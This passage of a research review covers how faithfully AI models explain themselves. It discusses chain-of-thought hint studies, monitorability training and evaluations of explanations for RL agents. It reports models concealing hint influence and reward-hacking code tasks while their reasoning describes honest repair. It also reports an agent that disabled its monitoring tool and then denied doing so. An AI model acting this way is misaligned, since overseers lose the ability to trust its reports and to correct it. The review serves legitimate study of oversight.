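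Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added hints to questions and tested models trained with RL to reason at length. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. When a hint changed a model's answer, a second language model judged whether the reasoning described the hint's effect rather than just repeating the hint. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described the effect in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training. The figures for the other two reasoning models were 68% for the one from the Gemini family and 47% for the one from the Qwen family. With a subtler hint, a black square beside the suggested option, DeepSeek-R1's figure was only 25%. When the user just objected and asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model attributed its change of answer to the objection.

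In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. The hints that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords such as "professor". The table shows results for eight of the models.

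| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (judge) | Reasoning mentions it (keywords) | Final answer mentions it (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
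| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress any mention of it in their final answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask for reasons. Either way, someone who sees only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would not learn about the hints.

Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

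The percentages also depend on how researchers count acknowledgements. A different procedure, which accepted certain phrases as acknowledgements and sent only unclear cases to three judges, raised Qwen3.5-27B's figure from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found in 2025. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a less strict judge and possible updates to the model. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single figure.

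### What further RL does to the reasoning

Chua and Evans propose that reasoning models do better because their RL training mostly rewards correct final answers and doesn't score the reasoning. Developers of older models often used a reward model, a program that scores the whole reply and may penalise an admission that looks like confusion. To test this, Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of replies, and it strongly preferred the ones that hid the hint. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models developers actually used.

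Rewarding only the answer doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning either. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' study, such training improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. When RL taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

In a task from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), a model receives faulty code and tests, and earns a reward if its repaired code passes them. It can cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs while its reasoning describes a search for the fault. Cheating earns the same reward as an honest repair, so the reward does not discourage the misleading description. Jia and colleagues found that standard RL can raise the reward while the reasoning still leaves out such shortcuts.

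They then changed how the model learns but kept the reward the same. In one version, the answer cannot draw directly on the prompt during the training update, so the model must learn to get the relevant information from its written reasoning. These changes made cheating more visible in the reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead added a training stage that strengthens the statistical link between reasoning and output. In three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, this stage restored most or all of a monitor's lost ability to oversee the model by reading its reasoning.

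Researchers can also reward faithfulness more directly. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. On unfamiliar kinds of hint, training that included rewritten reasoning scored 81%, while RL alone levelled off at about 67% and made the reasoning longer. However, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method's gain was 35 percentage points on hints but only two on more general questions. A model can evidently learn to report planted hints without becoming much better at reporting other causes.

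All these tests examine reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Users usually ask for reasons afterwards, and those replies can be false even about plain facts. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and then told the user that it hadn't.

### Reasons given before and after an answer

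*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares both kinds of self-written rationale with feature attributions, which come from outside the model. An attribution method changes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. Hong and Roth put the results into words with a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

The three models tested were small question-answering models, not agents. Each model read a passage and answered a question about it. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

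| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential part, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

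The rationale written after the answer is the closest equivalent to asking an agent why it acted. It helped much less than a stiff template that contained the right sentence. Rewording the attribution to make it more fluent removed most of its benefit.

The strong result for reasoning written beforehand is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. When GPT-5-mini received Llama's reasoning and had to predict the other two models' answers, its accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, so most of the benefit probably came from the information about the passage that the reasoning contained. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which helped GPT-5-mini predict that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded.

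### Training a model to report its own causes

A model's account of itself may be right simply because it is the obvious guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have arbitrary preferences. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two apartments that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100, and Macbeth picked the apartment with the higher score:

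score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here xᵢ is the apartment's value for attribute i on a common scale. The models learned from 50 of each character's choices and never saw the weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not guess his preference from common sense.

Plunkett and colleagues then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was close to zero for the original models, which had not learned the preferences. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences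 the researchers had not instilled.

This is good evidence that a model can report something true about itself that it has never read. But the reports describe general preferences, and a model could know those without observing any particular decision. The delivery robot's equivalent would be "I usually give a lot of weight to yellow signs", which might not explain today's detour.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict whether an experiment would change a single output and what the output would become. In one experiment, they removed a hint from a question. In another, they had the network process "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The table shows how often the predictions for Qwen3-8B were right on both counts.

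| Model making the prediction | Hint removed | Internal activity replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but it actually did in about half. The trained explainer was a modified copy of Qwen3-8B, so strictly speaking one copy was explaining another.

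An RL agent may also keep learning after it has been taught to explain itself. In a test on Qwen3-8B with hints, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that explanations stayed accurate as the model's behaviour changed if at least 70% of the training examples matched what it currently did. At 60% or below, they stopped being accurate.

### Self-report or an outside explainer?

The best argument for asking the agent itself is that it may have access to causes that an outsider can't see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the privileged access hypothesis. One test is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same training data does. In *Looking Inward* (2024), GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3 models passed it, and Li and colleagues' table shows a similar advantage for Qwen3-8B.

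Newer evidence weakens the case. In another test by Li and colleagues, models had to say what parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity represented. The closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, so having similar internal activity may matter more than being the same model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined studies in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well, so the models could have predicted the labels without consulting that activity.

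Karvonen and colleagues tested ordinary behaviour instead of planted hints. The model Gemma-3-27B misread what a function called randomNum(max, min) would return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' program renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30, so the names had evidently misled it. The researchers collected thousands of such investigations and trained models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other's behaviour as accurately as their own when given the same training data, and the trained models did not clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation.

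Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words produced explanations that helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Outside explainers have limits too. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve Opus's predictions.

An outside explainer has an advantage because it can base its answer on experiments, as AXIS does with a simulator, or on a record of behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues' language model does when it explains a separate policy. People can then check its claims against what the agent does. They can check a self-report the same way, but only if it makes a definite prediction. For example, "Because the floor is wet" implies that the robot would take the short corridor if the floor were dry. An engineer can test this by changing only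 that detail in the description and running the model again.

For now, it makes sense to treat a self-report as a suggestion about what to test. Karvonen and colleagues note that self-reports would be most valuable where experiments can't check them, for instance when a model may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but never wrote that down. False reports would also be hardest to detect in those cases.

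## How can one tell whether an answer is true and whether it helps?

An engineer can test by experiment whether the delivery robot's stated reason is true, but even a true answer may not help anyone predict what the robot will do or notice a fault in it. Researchers measure truth and usefulness differently, and an answer can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### What each measure can miss

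| Measure | What researchers check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the explanation matches what produced the decision | Whether anyone understands it |
| Task prediction | Whether people can say what the agent will do next | A wrong reason that usually gives the right prediction |
| Satisfaction | Whether people call the explanation clear, complete or useful | Whether it is true, and whether they understood it |
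| Trust | Whether people say they would rely on the agent | Whether the agent deserves it |
| Joint performance | How well a person and an agent do a task together | Whether the explanations had anything to do with the result |
| A language model's score | How another model rates the explanation | Errors that the judge has no means of detecting |

In the corridor log, the yellow sign and the water appeared separately on only 20 of 200 visits. The robot responds only to the sign, but it tells a visitor that it avoids water. The visitor finds this clear, trusts the robot more and predicts its choice correctly on 180 visits, or 90%. Yet the answer is unfaithful, and the visitor's prediction is wrong on the other 20 visits. On ten of those, the robot drives into the water. A printout of every number in the robot's network would be completely faithful but no use to the visitor.

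Some measures need no human participants. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of standard tests for comparing explanation methods, scores fidelity (another word for faithfulness) and stability, which broadly means that similar situations should get similar explanations. The argument for leaving people out is that studies with them take time and money, and that their judgments vary with their skill. But a stable explanation can be false, since a system that gave the floor as the reason for every action would be perfectly stable. Terra and colleagues come closer to testing truth by turning an explanation into rules and counting how often the rules choose the agent's action. Even so, rules about water would match the sign-following robot on 90% of visits.

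### Saliency maps as evidence for causes

Researchers often make a saliency map by blurring or masking part of an image and measuring how much the network's output changes. The map shows which pixels affected the output, but it doesn't establish what strategy the agent was following. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver and "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

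Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind by changing the game instead of the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and good agents often open a tunnel through the wall. A trained agent's map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. If so, the tunnel should have stayed bright wherever it appeared. But the brightness changed when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the screen, so it depended at least partly on location.

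The second game was Amidar, in which a player fills in a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The agent's map highlighted the score on the screen. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the map hardly changed. It correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not what the agent used it for. In the third test, enemies seemed to get brighter on the map as they came near the player. Measurements showed at most a weak relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

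These experiments used one agent per game, so they don't rule out that another agent aims at tunnels. They matter because saliency maps highlight pixels, while explanations refer to concepts. If the delivery robot had a camera, a bright patch covering both a puddle and the sign beside it would fit an explanation based on either one. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

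### Two explanations at once

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested whether saliency maps help people, and compared them with reward bars, which are charts that split a Q-value into kinds of reward. The 124 participants were divided into four groups, which saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. None of the participants had taken an AI course, but most had played strategy games.

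Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple game where it had to attack one of the objects on a map. Each time, they predicted its target and then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions for four main ideas, including that the agent tries to maximise its score and that it attacks enemies rather than friends.

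Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who saw reward bars did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). The bars also revealed that the agent wrongly expected penalties for hitting friendly units. It would never choose to attack these units, but it had learned to expect the penalties because it sometimes attacked them at random during training. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars. The maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die.

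The scoring probably favoured the bars a little, because they display the score the agent expects and "it maximises its score" was one of the four ideas. Of the 46 people who mentioned that idea, 36 had seen the bars.

Better descriptions didn't consistently lead to better predictions. No group improved during the session, and at three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. In one of those cases, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some with both tried to consider everything they had seen.

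*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports results from a standard workload questionnaire. People who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. People who saw both felt more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps would add up to. They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. However, the combined display offered up to four times as many saliency maps as the maps-only display, so the amount of material may have caused the overload. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on request, which seems sensible because people often predicted the easy decisions well without any.

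### Opinions and right answers

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on ratings, which measure people's opinions of an explanation but not whether they can use it. They propose testing whether people can debug an agent or work with it. To test debugging, researchers might ask a person to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal or say what change would alter its choice.

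Gyevnar and Towers describe weaknesses in these tests too. The next action may be easy to guess, and the explanation can't mention it without giving away the answer. A goal test requires several agents trained for different goals. A team may finish its task well without any explanation, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives none. They also recommend keeping ratings alongside the tests, because a person who is confident and wrong may be worse off than one given no explanation.

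Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tried the goal test on 100 people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, with discouraging results. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

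| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of rewards expected over 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the agent almost as well from the sentence as from the video, but their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time. They rated the reward chart lowest, but their accuracy with it was second-highest, mostly because they could recognise the agent whose goal was to die by its negative rewards.

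Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes played badly, so clearer instructions and better agents might raise these figures. The most successful explanation was essentially footage of the agent playing. The study didn't include randomly chosen footage, so we can't tell how much choosing the clips carefully helped.

### A summary that people prefer

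A text summary can be much more popular than clips without being more useful. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which captions recordings of an agent and has a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarise the agent's strategy. The model writes several summaries, and the system picks a representative one. In a study of 192 people, 75.5% preferred these summaries to clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the program that selects important moments.

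Participants then used either a text summary or clips to identify the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, people given the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. The study therefore gives good evidence of a preference, but no evidence that the text helps people recognise an agent better than clips do.

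Admoni and colleagues also compared the summaries with ones written by graduate students who had watched the agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.84 both for covering the students' points and for making points the students accepted. The students followed the same writing guidelines as GPT-4 Turbo, which may have made the texts more alike. More importantly, two summaries can agree about what an agent does without agreeing about why. One participant, puzzled by the agent's apparently random turns, wrote that "The summary explains why." But GPT-4 Turbo had only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess from behaviour.

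### Working with the agent

An explanation can also be faithful without making a measurable difference. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play Overcooked with a hierarchical agent. The system announced the sub-task that the agent's upper level had chosen, such as "I want to put onion in pot". Fourteen people saw the announcements as text, ten heard them, and fourteen received none.

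People without explanations averaged 125.0 points, and those with explanations averaged 114.2. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136), and neither were the differences in workload or in ratings of the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha planned the study to detect a large effect and acknowledge that it was too small to detect the medium-sized one they observed. With groups of this size, they would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about 30% of the time.

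The averages and their spread imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit to players like these is unlikely. But most of them were experienced gamers, and several who received text didn't notice it until later sessions. The announcements also stated what the agent was about to do, which a good player can often see from its movements, but not why. The agent sometimes changed its sub-task halfway through, so an announcement that was true when it appeared could be misleading a second later.

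Scores rose fastest among people who heard the explanations, by 11.2 points per session compared with 5.4 for people who heard none. This difference wasn't significant either, and the people who heard explanations may have improved faster only because they started lower. A larger study with beginners would be a better test of whether explanations speed up learning.

### When a language model is the judge

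Studies with people are slow, so researchers increasingly ask language models to score explanations. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting a language model to explain an RL agent. The simplest, prompting the model to reason step by step, often produced errors. Adding a tree search, which explores alternative lines of reasoning, raised larger models' scores by an average of 23% for soundness and 17% for fidelity. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, raised smaller models' scores by 58% and 52%.

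Judgments by a language model supported these findings. The model's agreement with human assessors was 0.77, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.88. This is good evidence that the model can stand in for those assessors, but not that either can recognise the real cause of a decision. A person and a language model would probably both approve of "because the floor was wet" if neither knew about the sign. The percentages also measure improvement over a weak baseline, so they don't show that the explanations were usually right.

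The criteria matter as much as the judge. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues assess language models' explanations of RL failures for coherence, helpfulness and stability, but a false explanation could score well on all three. The judge that scored AXIS also penalised explanations for leaving out exact distances. A judge is most useful when researchers already know the cause and ask it only whether the explanation names that cause.

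### A sound test

A better test of a question-answering system would use agents whose behaviour has causes the researchers chose. They could train two delivery robots, one penalised for passing yellow signs and the other for driving through water, with signs and water appearing independently during training. They would then change the signs and the water separately to confirm that each robot had learned what they intended. In a building where signs and water nearly always appear together, the robots would behave almost identically but for different reasons. When asked "Why did you take the long corridor?", a system that always gave water as the reason would be right about only one robot.

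Towers and colleagues planted goals in much the same way, and tests of language models' self-reports do the same with hints. Planted causes are usually simpler than the ones agents learn by themselves, so a good score on these tests is necessary but not enough to show that an agent's explanations are reliable.

Some questions should contain false assumptions about what the robot did or what it was avoiding. The researchers should mix these with questions whose assumptions are true, then count how often the system accepts a false assumption and how often it rejects a true one. Otherwise a system could score well by rejecting every assumption.

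The users should choose the foils by watching the robot, writing down what they had expected it to do, and asking why it didn't. Researchers who write the questions tend to choose foils that their system can handle, whereas a visitor may ask why the robot didn't wait, turn back or call a cleaner. Questions that the system can't answer should count against it.

Finally, the answers should be compared with simply watching the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or none and asked them to identify what had made an agent fail. That is a good task, but a stricter comparison would give the group without explanations the same amount of time to watch the robot. Both groups would then predict its choices on new visits, including some with a sign and no water, and state how confident they were.

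A study also needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If the people who had only watched the robot predicted its actions just as well, a short video would be a simpler way to prepare visitors than a system that answers questions.
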